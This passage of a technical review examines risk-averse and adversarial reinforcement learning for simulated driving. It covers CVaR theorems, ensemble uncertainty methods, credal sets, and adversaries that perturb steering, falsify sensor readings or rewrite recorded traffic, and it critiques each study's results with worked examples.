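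The adversary learned to save its budget. It interfered most at the start, where the agent stands close to the lava. With a larger budget, it made random moves less frequent than usual while the agent was far from both the lava and the goal, and on some runs this rebuilt its budget for the last stretch. RARARL's adversary gains nothing by saving, because acting on one turn does not reduce what it can do later.

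### One budget for chance and ignorance

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) extends the theorem to an agent that is unsure which model of the world is correct. The agent starts with a probability for each model and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. The adversary can change the starting probabilities as well as the transitions within each model, but the product of all its factors must stay at or below 1/α. The worst case it can produce again equals the CVaR, which reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

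The agent in the first section considers crash probabilities of zero and 2 per cent equally likely. With a budget of 20, the adversary can use a factor of 2 to make the 2 per cent model certain and the remaining factor of 10 to raise the crash probability in that model to 20 per cent. The average is then −92, the same as for an agent that knows the crash probability is 1 per cent, so CVaR includes the full danger whether it comes from chance or from ignorance of the crash probability.

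*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) contrasts this approach with robust planning, which optimises for the worst model in a set, however unlikely that model is. Robust planning can give up a lot of performance to guard against an improbable model. It also usually optimises the average outcome within each model, so the resulting policy can still carry a small risk of disaster on any one run.

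Rigter and colleagues find a policy by turning the problem into a game and searching through possible sequences of moves. They report better results than earlier methods on two test problems. But the agent in their game sees the remaining budget, as in the method of Chow and colleagues, and the two games are the same when there is only one possible model. The flaw in that method therefore undermines the claim that the game yields the best policy, though the theorem about a fixed policy still holds.

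Ni and Lai conclude that if the transition probabilities used to calculate CVaR are wrong by up to a factor K, the worst CVaR at level α is the ordinary CVaR at level α/K. This holds in the overtaking example. With K = 2, the crash probability may be 2 per cent, and the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is then −194, the same as the CVaR over the worst 2.5 per cent at the original crash probability.

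For longer runs the rule is too lenient. If every transition can be wrong by a factor of 2, ten transitions can make a run 1,024 times as likely, but halving α accounts for only one factor of 2. If K limited the error over the whole run, the rule would hold, and combining an adversary with an aversion to risk would be the same as giving the adversary a larger budget.

### Exponential risk in Q-learning

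Gao and colleagues came closest to RARARL itself. They kept its ensemble penalty for choosing actions but changed the learning rule so that bad surprises move the estimates more than good ones. In the notation used above, a single agent's Q-values converge to the solution of:

Q(s, a) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)))]

This applies the exponential risk measure one step at a time. The paper treats the result as the exponential measure of the total discounted return, but the two are equal in general only without discounting. To match the measure of the total, β would have to be multiplied by γ at each step.

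The proof also shows that every table in the ensemble converges to the same values. The ensemble penalty therefore disappears with enough training, and any lasting caution comes from the exponential.

### Whether two learning agents settle down

All the equivalences describe an adversary that has found its best response. They are useful for training only if the two learners approach an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own.

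Alternating training can fail to find an equilibrium even in a trivial game. Suppose the protagonist chooses one of two lanes and the adversary chooses a lane to block. If they take turns learning the best response to each other, the protagonist moves to the free lane, the adversary blocks it, and the cycle never ends. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. RARL's agents act simultaneously and can face this problem. RARARL's agents take turns, and a finite zero-sum game with turns and no hidden information always has an equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. But RARARL's game need not be zero-sum, because its agents have separate risk terms, and even if an equilibrium exists, training may not find it.

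Godbout and colleagues give a convergence proof for ACReL in which the adversary learns much faster than the agent. They assume that rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, and acknowledge that convexity is restrictive. In the key lemma as printed, the average return is also convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, but the argument needs the reverse when the agent maximises. In the lava experiment, some training runs ended with poor policies. The researchers suggest that an agent that seldom reaches the goal may learn only to avoid the lava.

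Gao and colleagues prove convergence for RAM-Q, a version of their method in which both agents store a value for every pair of actions and calculate an equilibrium at each step. The proof requires an equilibrium to exist and makes further assumptions that they say break easily during training. RA3-Q, the adversarial method in their trading experiment, drops these assumptions and has no convergence guarantee when both agents learn. Gao and colleagues also list RARARL as having no guarantee.

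More can be proved for linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and all costs are squares. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) cites a proof that policy optimisation converges to equilibria in zero-sum games of this type. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied the stability and convergence of RARL in the same systems.

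A one-dimensional example shows why stability is a concern. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose the driver's steering leaves 90 per cent of this distance after each step, and the adversary adds a push w:

x′ = 0.9x + w

At each step the adversary receives a reward of x² minus a penalty of cw², where c sets the size of the penalty for pushing. A constant push w eventually holds the car at a distance of 10w, which gives the adversary a net reward of (100 − c)w² per step. If c is below 100, a harder push always increases this reward, so the adversary has no best response and its pushes grow without limit. Against a better driver, whose steering halves the distance at each step, the same push holds the car at 2w, and any c above 4 prevents this unlimited growth.

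*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the general condition, without which the adversary "may supply arbitrarily large perturbations". The penalty on these perturbations is closely related to β in the exponential risk measure. Shifting normally distributed noise of variance σ² by w produces a divergence of w²/(2σ²), so a more cautious agent, with a larger β, faces an adversary that is penalised less for each shift.

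With a penalty of 50, training would break down against the first driver and remain stable against the second. Whether the adversary can be trained safely therefore depends on how well the protagonist already drives. RARARL's adversary has only nine actions, so it can't push without limit, but this dependence is still a reason to introduce it later, as Pan and colleagues did. No theorem establishes how well the protagonist must drive by then.

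## Simulated driving with estimates of uncertainty

A driving agent can learn to be cautious without an adversary if it estimates how uncertain each action is. Several groups have trained such agents in ordinary simulated traffic, mostly at intersections, and measured both the collisions avoided and the time lost.

### Ten networks with fixed random parts

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a car to cross an intersection with up to four other vehicles. A quarter of these vehicles stop at the intersection, and the rest keep driving regardless of what the car does. Four times a second, the car chooses to go, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the other side, −1 for a collision and small penalties for jerky motion.

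Ten separate networks estimate the Q-values. Each estimate is the sum of two parts:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training changes only the first part. The second part, called a random prior function, is a network of the same design that keeps its random starting weights, and β sets its influence. Suppose the correct value in a familiar situation is 8 and the priors of two networks contribute 3 and −2. The trained parts then learn 5 and 10, so both networks output 8. In an unfamiliar situation, the trained parts have not learned to cancel the priors, so their outputs usually differ.

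After training, the driver considers only actions for which the standard deviation of the ten Q-values is less than 0.2 times their mean, and takes the one with the highest mean. Hoel and colleagues chose 0.2 because the ratio of standard deviation to mean for chosen actions averaged about 0.04 in ordinary test episodes and exceeded 0.15 only 1 per cent of the time. If no action meets this limit, the car performs an emergency version of "give way", with no limit on jerk and twice the usual limit on braking.

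The trained driver still collided occasionally in conditions like those in training, but it had no collisions once this rule was added. In one of the prevented crashes, the driver had originally braked too late, and the ratio had risen well before the impact. The researchers explain that such situations were rare in training, so the trained parts had not adapted to the priors. However, the test set had only 100 episodes, and a driver that collides in 3 per cent of episodes would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all safely.

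A second test made the other vehicles faster. Their desired speeds were 8 to 12 metres per second in training, and their speed rose to as much as 20 in the test. The rule prevented most of the resulting collisions but not all, and the car used the emergency action more often as speeds increased. Hoel and colleagues give the collision rates only as curves. In one example, the networks' mean Q-value was highest for crossing ahead of a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second. The ratio then rose above 0.2 for every action, and the car braked in time.

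### A limit instead of a penalty

The four-head example used earlier to explain RARARL shows how a limit differs from a penalty. The estimates for overtaking have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.46. For following, the ratio is 0.09. A limit of 0.2 on this ratio rules out overtaking, and RARARL's penalty leads to the same choice.

If following had a mean of 6 instead of 8, the two rules would choose different actions. With a multiplier of 0.1, RARARL's protagonist would score overtaking at 7.3 and following at 5.95, so it would overtake. A driver with the limit ignores disagreement below it but rejects any action whose disagreement exceeds it, whatever the expected reward, so it would still follow.

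The ratio does not depend on the scale of the rewards, whereas the effect of RARARL's penalty does. But when the mean is close to zero, as it is when success and a collision are about equally likely, even slight disagreement between the networks pushes the ratio over the limit. If the mean is negative, the ratio is negative too, and the action passes however much the networks disagree.

The two methods also apply caution at different times. RARARL's risk term apparently acts only during training. Hoel and colleagues' driver trains without caution, following one randomly chosen network in each episode, and applies the limit afterwards. It can therefore learn from crashes in the simulator and later use disagreement between the networks as a warning.

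A limit is useful only if the driver has something safe to do when no action meets it. Braking before an intersection is usually safe, but braking in the middle of one can cause a crash.

### Measuring chance and inexperience separately

Hoel and colleagues had each of the ten networks in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (EQN) estimate the whole distribution of the return, because disagreement between networks does not measure randomness in outcomes.

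Each network takes the situation and a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1, and outputs a quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability τ. For overtaking the lorry, the correct output is −500 when τ is below 0.01 and 10 when it is above. At τ = 0.05, the training loss is 19 times as large for an estimate that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles near the value that 5 per cent of returns fall below.

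The driver calculates two variances from these outputs. It measures chance by averaging the ten networks' outputs at each of 32 values of τ and taking the variance of the 32 averages. It measures inexperience by averaging each network's outputs over τ and taking the variance of the ten averages.

Suppose there are two networks and two equally likely outcomes. One network predicts −10 and 10, and the other predicts 10 both times. The averages across networks are 0 and 10, so the variance due to chance is 25. The networks' means are also 0 and 10, so the variance due to inexperience is 25 as well. By the law of total variance, the variance due to chance should be 50, the average of the networks' separate variances of 100 and 0. EQN's measure of chance is therefore too low when the networks disagree, although the variance due to inexperience should then give a warning.

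The method can also miss rare crashes, because the lowest of the 32 values of τ is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If a network learned the exact quantiles for overtaking, all 32 outputs would be 10, and the measured variance would be zero instead of 2,575. Real networks produce smoother curves, and the training loss squares errors of up to 10, which pulls low quantiles towards rare bad outcomes. The outputs may therefore still partly reflect the crash, but the method is not designed to detect a danger that affects fewer than one run in 32.

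The agent takes the action with the highest mean return if both variances are below their limits, σₐ² for chance and σₑ² for inexperience. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over. It stops the vehicle before the intersection if braking at 3 metres per second squared still allows this, and follows the agent's original recommendation if not. At the full speed of 15 metres per second, stopping takes 37.5 metres, so the limits do not protect a vehicle that is closer to the intersection than this.

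### The cost of caution at a blocked view

Hoel and colleagues tested EQN in a traffic simulator, Simulation of Urban Mobility, with a 12-metre truck that had to cross a road partly hidden from view. The truck received a reward of 10 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −10 for coming too close to another vehicle. They made the cars on that road ignore the truck to cause more collisions and make differences between drivers clearer. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing drivers but do not predict rates on real roads.

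In sparse traffic, a truck that learned quantiles but maximised its average return approached at full speed, took 15.8 seconds to cross and collided in 10.8 per cent of episodes. A truck trained to maximise the CVaR over the worst half of outcomes slowed down near the hidden area, took 24 seconds to cross and collided in 0.1 per cent of episodes.

The faster truck's quantiles showed the danger, but under its reward function the benefit of speed outweighed the risk. With γ at 0.95, the discounted reward for a crossing is about 4.4 after 15.8 seconds and 2.9 after 24. A rough calculation from these averages, ignoring near misses, suggests that raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 20 would make the slower approach better on average as well. Hoel and colleagues object that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training, but doubling one penalty would hardly do that.

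In dense traffic, they compared more drivers:

| Driver | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantiles, average return | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Quantiles, CVaR over the worst half | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Quantiles, CVaR over the worst tenth | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Quantiles, σₐ = 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Ten networks with priors, no limits | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
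| EQN, σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, σₐ = 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

As on RARARL's race track, better value estimates help a great deal even before any explicit caution is added. EQN without limits collides less than a quarter as often as plain DQN and completes its drives in about the same time. However, EQN took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, while DQN took 12.

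The last three rows are the table's best evidence that measuring both uncertainties is useful. Tightening the limit on chance from 1.5 to 1 removes the remaining collisions but adds 24 seconds to each crossing. Adding a limit on disagreement also removes them and adds less than 2 seconds. The researchers conclude that disagreement reveals rare situations even in the kind of traffic the truck trained in. Every driver was tested on the same 1,000 episodes, and a result of no collisions in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a collision in about one crossing in 300.

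A designer can adjust the limits after training, but has to retrain Hoel and colleagues' CVaR driver for every α. They show why with a small problem. Suppose a driver can give up for a return of 0, or continue and then choose between a certain return of 1 and a gamble with a higher average but a bad tail. A cautious driver should continue and take the 1. But if its estimates come from a driver that gambles, continuing looks dangerous, and the cautious driver gives up.

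The limits have a similar weakness. The variances are for the returns of a driver that always follows its own recommendations, but the backup policy could still stop the truck later. Driving on may therefore look riskier than it is early in the approach, which could explain some of the extra crossing time.

### Drivers that maximise CVaR

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) avoided retraining for each α by giving α to the networks as an input. They drew a new α for each training episode, so a single policy learned many levels of caution. The critic estimates the mean and variance of the return, and the method calculates CVaR from these by assuming that returns are normally distributed.

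The assumption of a normal distribution fits crashes poorly. For overtaking, the true CVaR over the worst 2 per cent is −245, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives about −118. The paper's formula also appears to contain an error. For a normal distribution, the CVaR over the worst 2 per cent is the mean minus 2.42 standard deviations. The printed formula subtracts only 0.79 standard deviations at α = 0.02, and it still subtracts 0.29 at α = 1, where it should subtract nothing. If the program used this formula, its most cautious driver maximised roughly the average over the worst half of outcomes. The values of α would then still rank the drivers by caution, but would not give the share of outcomes considered.

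Tang and colleagues tested left turns across oncoming traffic and merges onto a highway, with other vehicles that randomly yielded to the car, ignored it or accelerated. After training, they ran 100 trials in each of six conditions with faster traffic, denser traffic or both. In the left turns, policies with α at 0.3 or below completed every trial without a collision. Among standard risk-neutral algorithms, D4PG, which learns the distribution of returns but maximises its average, produced collisions in 1 to 5 per cent of trials, and PPO in 15 to 49 per cent.

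The merges were less encouraging. The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the six altered conditions and includes DDPG, the standard method on which Tang and colleagues built theirs:

| Driver | Collisions | Completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1–5% | 95–99% |

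When the traffic changed, the most cautious drivers avoided collisions mainly by not merging, although they had completed every merge in the original traffic. Tang and colleagues had seen the same behaviour when they tried to make an ordinary driver safer by raising the collision penalty from 50 to 1,000. The driver at α = 1 is a poor baseline because it crashed more often than DDPG even in the original traffic. Compared with DDPG, the driver at α = 0.6 avoided a few collisions per hundred attempts but abandoned many more merges.

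Tang and colleagues also tested the trained policies in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, without further training. In left turns, the collision rate was 42 per cent at α = 1, 24 per cent at 0.5 and zero at 0.2. In merges, it fell from 24 per cent at α = 1 to 2 per cent at 0.2. The cautious policy also completed more merges, 83 per cent compared with 76 per cent at α = 1, so caution does not always lower the success rate.

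In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) combined a CVaR-based driving agent with a separate safety check. They argued that the distribution of returns in traffic has several peaks, so they learned its quantiles instead of assuming it was normal. Before each action, the check assumes the worst about hidden vehicles, measurement errors and other drivers. If, under these assumptions, the action would leave the car able neither to stop in time nor to clear the intersection, an emergency manoeuvre replaces it. The agent receives 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for proposing an action that fails the check.

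No driver collided in the 30 test scenarios, because all of them used the check. The comparison is therefore about time and comfort. The interference score below is the sum of the squared emergency jerks, divided by the number of episodes. The first two columns are for accurate sensors, and the last two are for sensors with a position error of about 2 metres:

| Driver | Time | Interference | Time, noisy sensors | Interference, noisy sensors |
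|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, tuned for comfort | 11.7 s | 10.0 | 11.1 s | 25.5 |
| CVaR, tuned for speed | 9.8 s | 25.0 | 8.8 s | 43.1 |
| DQN | 20.0 s | 10.8 | 21.4 s | 14.2 |
| Fastest action that passes the check | 7.7 s | 83.6 | 7.8 s | 92.3 |

With accurate sensors, the comfortable CVaR driver was much faster than DQN and needed slightly less interference. With noisy sensors it was still faster, but it needed nearly twice as much interference as DQN. Kamran and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of ten values of α for each purpose, which favours the CVaR driver. They did not test a quantile driver that maximises its average return, so the advantage over DQN may come partly from learning quantiles rather than from caution.

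In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) had earlier put risk into the reward. The car lost reward whenever a worst-case calculation showed that it might be unable either to stop or to get clear in time. They report that this driver drove more safely than one penalised only for collisions and was less overcautious than a rule-based driver. The method needs no estimate of uncertainty, but the designer has to define the worst case in advance.

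### A shortcut with too few records

CVaR protects a driver only from dangers included in the estimates used to calculate it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a car that uses recorded data to plan a route across a small grid. The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so it ends in a crash 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Its average return is 20.4, while a safe detour of 26 steps always returns 14.

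The data contain 1,000 visits to every ordinary square but only k visits to each hazardous one, with k between 1 and 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- One uses the observed share of crashes as the crash probability and maximises its average return.
- One uses the same estimate but maximises the CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes.
- One considers a range of crash probabilities and prepares for the worst of them, again using CVaR.

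The range is an example of a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that is plausible given the data. Here, a crash probability is plausible if it makes the records at least 15 per cent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k visits without a crash, the upper end of the range is:

1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This is 85 per cent after one visit, 21 per cent after eight and 9 per cent after twenty.

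The first agent took the shortcut in almost every case. The second took it when the squares had few recorded visits. After four visits, for example, a hazardous square has a 66 per cent chance of having no recorded crashes, so the agent often estimated a crash probability of zero, and its estimates included no bad outcomes to avoid. The agent with the credal set did not crash at any value of k.

The experiment does not include an agent that uses the credal set and maximises its average return in the worst plausible case. With enough visits, the range would narrow to about 10 per cent, and such an agent would take the shortcut because an average return of 20.4 is higher than 14. The credal set therefore prevents crashes while the danger is unknown, but preventing them after that depends on CVaR.

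The same credal range would help the agent decide whether to overtake the lorry. After 100 overtakes without a crash, random prior functions would not make an ensemble disagree, because the situation is familiar and only the crash is missing from the data. The credal range still allows a crash probability of up to 1.9 per cent. Overtaking could then be worth as little as 0.4 on average, so an agent that assumes the worst value in the range would stay behind the lorry. It would start overtaking after about 160 overtakes without a crash in the data. This works only because the designer has told the agent that a crash is possible and carries a penalty of 500.

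The grid task also depends on having plenty of data about the safe detour. With 1,000 visits to each ordinary square, the detour's worst plausible crash probability is 4.6 per cent. With 100 visits, it would be about 38 per cent, and the agent could no longer tell that the detour was safe.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

An automated driver on a real road can't count earlier visits to exactly the same situation, so it needs another way to tell when it lacks experience. To test whether disagreement between networks could do this, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of cars crossing a simulated truck's path from 15 to 25 metres per second. Collisions rose sharply when there was no limit on disagreement. A strict limit kept them close to zero, although more episodes ended with the truck still waiting.

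This result required enough networks and strong enough priors. Ten networks without priors drove reasonably well in familiar traffic, with collisions in 3 per cent of episodes. But when the priors were too weak or the networks too few, the disagreement between the networks was too small to identify dangerous situations outside the training conditions. Good driving in familiar traffic therefore does not show that an ensemble will recognise unfamiliar traffic. Very strong priors also cause problems, because the trained parts have difficulty adapting to them. Raising β from 300 to 1,000 increased the average crossing time from 38 to 44.6 seconds.

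Löhr and colleagues found worse failures in image recognition. They trained networks to classify blood cells and then corrupted the images. As accuracy fell, the uncertainty of ensembles of ten networks rose only slightly. The researchers also tested the networks on other kinds of medical image and calculated how often an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. One ensemble scored 78 per cent on tissue slides but only 9 per cent on retinal images and 4 per cent on breast scans, so retinal images and breast scans usually received a lower uncertainty than blood cells.

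The same kind of ensemble did better when it had learned to classify everyday objects, scoring between 91 and 97 per cent on unfamiliar pictures. Löhr and colleagues' method, which measures how many training images resemble the new one, scored above 90 per cent in both settings. The researchers were comparing their own method with others, and they tested only image classifiers, with no driving involved.

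RARARL's measure of risk is open to doubt because its ten heads have no prior functions and share their image-processing layers. The tests used a single track, so they could not show whether the heads would disagree more on an unfamiliar one.

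## Simulated driving against learned adversaries

The drivers in the previous section met dangerous situations only as often as the simulated traffic produced them, whereas a learned adversary is trained to produce them. In driving research, adversaries have interfered with the car's steering and acceleration, falsified its sensor readings and taken control of other vehicles. What the adversary controls limits what the driver can learn. For example, practice against a force on the steering prepares a driver for gusts of wind or a badly calibrated steering system, but not for a car that pulls out of a side road.

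### Interfering with steering and acceleration

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep its lane or change lanes on a straight three-lane road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration by up to 0.6 metres per second squared and its steering by up to 4 degrees, each 20 per cent of the maximum. There were no other vehicles, so a "collision" in this study means the car left the road.

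The experiments compared two training methods. In RARL, each agent trains against the other's latest policy. In neural fictitious self-play, each trains against an average of the other's past behaviour, which should stop the two from endlessly readjusting to each other's latest change.

In the zero-sum version of the game, the largest permitted disturbance was almost always the adversary's best choice. Ma and colleagues saw training fail in several ways. The driver could become too cautious, never recover from failures early in training, or adapt so closely to the constant maximum disturbance that it coped badly with any other.

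The researchers therefore made the game only partly competitive. The adversary still receives −r, but at each step it also receives a bonus of 3 for keeping its acceleration disturbance below the limit and another 3 for doing the same with its steering disturbance. It draws both disturbances from a normal distribution, so it collects the bonuses reliably only if it aims well below the limit. The researchers wanted the adversary to start gently and push harder as the driver improved.

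The bonus is large enough that the adversary can earn more by keeping the car on the road than by forcing it off. The driver can earn at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for each step that the run continues. Forcing the car off the road brings at most 11 and ends the run. Without discounting, continuing therefore earns more whenever five or more steps (a quarter of a second) remain. The published reward encourages the adversary to disturb the driver without making it fail, yet the safest driver in the study came from this version of the game.

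After training, Ma and colleagues froze each driver and trained a new adversary against it. The race-track experiment may have lacked this fairer test. The driver from partly competitive self-play never left the road, and its reward stayed at about 400 per run. A baseline driver trained without disturbances began with a high reward and no failures, but got worse quickly as the adversary learned. The RARL drivers earned about as much as this baseline.

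The researchers also changed the car itself, by limiting how fast the steering could move or varying the distance between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained drivers then did worse than the ordinarily trained baseline on both reward and staying on the road. Partly competitive self-play was the only adversarial method that improved safety, and it slightly reduced reward. The study did not include a driver trained with random disturbances, so it does not show how much of that improvement required an adversary that learns.

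### Falsifying the sensor readings

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the driver must turn left across oncoming traffic. The adversary changes the driver's observations rather than controlling a vehicle. These observations are the car's own speed and heading, and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car, and a search finds small changes to the readings that push the driver's network towards choosing it. Each reading can change by at most ε.

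IGCARL stands for intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning. "General-sum" means that the two agents' rewards need not add up to zero. The adversary receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each step the driver receives its speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 metres per second, and it loses 1 for a collision.

Pan and colleagues objected that RARL's adversary may learn to cause harm short of a crash, and the same objection would apply to a zero-sum adversary here. In a 30-step episode, holding a full-speed car to half speed throughout reduces the driver's return by 15, whereas a crash after 20 steps reduces it by 11 (the penalty of 1 plus ten steps of lost reward). IGCARL's adversary is rewarded only for collisions, so it favours the crash even without a bonus for variance.

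The driver learns under two constraints, which should keep it driving well when nobody is attacking. The first limits how many future collisions the adversary's value estimate predicts for the action the driver would take with accurate readings. The second limits how much false readings change the driver's action.

The table gives collision rates over 200 test episodes, averaged over training runs. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard learning algorithm, and DARRL is an earlier method that also trains against false readings.

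| Driver | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Mean speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% | 13.1 m/s |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 0.0% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 92.3% | 13.1 m/s |
| DARRL | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% | 12.8 m/s |
| IGCARL | 0.0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% | 12.6 m/s |

IGCARL collides far less often than the other three against the larger attacks, but plain SAC is the safest of the four against the smallest. Without an attack, IGCARL is only about 4 per cent slower than SAC. The abstract claims that IGCARL raises the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent. This is the relative increase over DARRL at the largest ε, from 68.2 to 87.2 per cent, or 19 percentage points. At the smallest ε, DARRL succeeds slightly more often than IGCARL.

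Both DARRL and IGCARL collide less at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the higher limit permits every attack that the lower one does. Either the rows combine results from drivers trained separately for each limit, or the adversary failed to find the strongest attacks. In the second case, the drivers are more vulnerable than the table suggests.

The comparison also gives little evidence about the general-sum reward. DARRL's adversary already looks for collisions, but it plans only one step ahead, whereas IGCARL's learns sequences of attacks. The experiment does not test IGCARL with a zero-sum adversary, and the effect of the constraints appears only in an illustration of one left turn. IGCARL's gain over DARRL could come from planning ahead, the constraints or both.

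The steadiness of a driver's actions can be a misleading measure of its robustness. Of the baseline drivers, the one trained with the algorithm TD3 reacted least to small changes in its readings, yet it completed only 3.4 per cent of its turns against the learned adversary at ε = 0.03.

### Rewriting recorded traffic

In other work, the adversary controls another vehicle. *Adversarially Robust Control* (Kuutti et al., 2021) trains a following car against several adversaries that drive the car in front. Closed-loop Adversarial Training (CAT, 2023) takes recordings of real traffic and alters one vehicle's path to endanger the car being trained.

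*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) builds on CAT and uses it as a baseline. A network trained to forecast traffic proposes 32 possible paths for a vehicle near the driver. The adversary then picks a path by multiplying the probability that the vehicle would take it by the probability that it leads to a collision with the driver. A path with a 20 per cent chance of being taken and a 30 per cent chance of causing a collision scores 0.06. A path that is certain to cause a collision but has only a 1 per cent chance of being taken scores 0.01, so the adversary favours the more likely path. The adversary is thus penalised for unlikely behaviour, much like the one in the theorem about the exponential risk measure.

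The researchers used 480 nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and kept 98 of them for testing. They trained drivers in four main ways. The first used the recordings unchanged, and the second used CAT. The third replaced CAT's attacks with ones selected to be avoidable. The fourth, the full AlignADV method, also chose which situations the driver should practise.

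| Training | Crashes, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Avoidable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| AlignADV | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Even the best driver crashes in about one in eight normal recordings, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods. CAT lowers the crash rate under attack by 4.5 percentage points, nearly twice the combined standard deviation between training runs. In normal traffic it lowers the rate by 2.7 points, less than that deviation. The driver also completes more of its route in both conditions, so stopping does not explain the lower crash rates.

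### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to adversarial training is that an adversary looking for crashes will find some that no driver could prevent, such as when a car in the next lane swerves into the driver's door. Every action then ends in the same penalty, so the driver learns nothing about which action is better. It may, however, learn to avoid any place where such attacks happen.

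Suppose a simulated driver gets a reward of 10 for crossing a junction, −100 for crashing and 0 for waiting. If unavoidable attacks cause a crash in a share q of its crossings, the average reward for crossing is 10(1 − q) − 100q. Once q exceeds about 9 per cent, the driver does best never to cross, and it still has not learned to cross safely. A smaller share does less harm. At 4 per cent, the average reward for crossing is still 5.6.

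Mei and colleagues measured how often the problem arises by having an expert program that knew exactly where every other vehicle would go drive through each altered recording. They counted an attack as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85 per cent of the route. The expert solved 96.05 per cent of the paths that the original network proposed, leaving 606 unsolved. These figures are consistent with 32 paths for each of the 480 recordings.

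This evidence suggests that the driver can avoid a collision in most of an adversary's possible attacks. But the adversary favours those of the 32 paths that are most likely to cause a collision, so well over 4 per cent of the attacks a driver actually faces could be unsolvable.

The expert is also an imperfect test of whether an attack is solvable. It brakes for threats ahead or to the side, accelerates away from a threat behind if the road is clear, and otherwise follows its lane, so an attack that only a swerve would avoid counts as unsolvable. The opposite error, which may matter more, is that an attack counts as solvable when the expert escapes it only by knowing the future, even though no driver relying on its sensors could react in time.

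To remove the unsolvable attacks, the researchers adjusted the network with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred output in a pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred path in each pair was one that the expert had survived or, if it had failed on all 32 paths, the one on which it had got further. Only 20 unsolvable paths remained. The attacks stayed about as close as before. The average minimum time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed and direction, went from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds.

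Training on the adjusted attacks brought a modest improvement over CAT. The crash rate fell by 1.2 points in normal traffic, equivalent to about one of the 98 test recordings and less than the standard deviation between training runs. Under attack it fell by 2.5 points. Route completion rose by a little over 2 points in both conditions, which is consistent with the objection that unsolvable attacks had been making the driver slightly too cautious.

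The objection therefore applies more to Ma and colleagues' zero-sum experiments, where the adversary had no incentive to limit its attacks, than to CAT. It applies less to CAT because CAT's driver was safer and proceeded more readily than one trained on the recordings alone. CAT's adversary must choose among paths that a forecasting network predicts are possible, and that restriction may already remove most of the useless attacks.

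An avoidable attack can still be unrealistic. False sensor readings calculated from the driver's own network resemble a computer intrusion more than rain on a lens. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also tests IGCARL with random noise and reports that its actions changed only slightly, but that test does not measure collisions. How much the training helps with ordinary sensor errors is still unknown.

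### Choosing what to practise

Another reply to the objection is to use a curriculum, which matches the difficulty of the attacks to the driver's ability. AlignADV regularly predicts the probability p that the current driver would get through each situation in its library, and selects situations in proportion to 1 − p. It selects a situation with a 20 per cent chance of success eight times as often as one with a 90 per cent chance.

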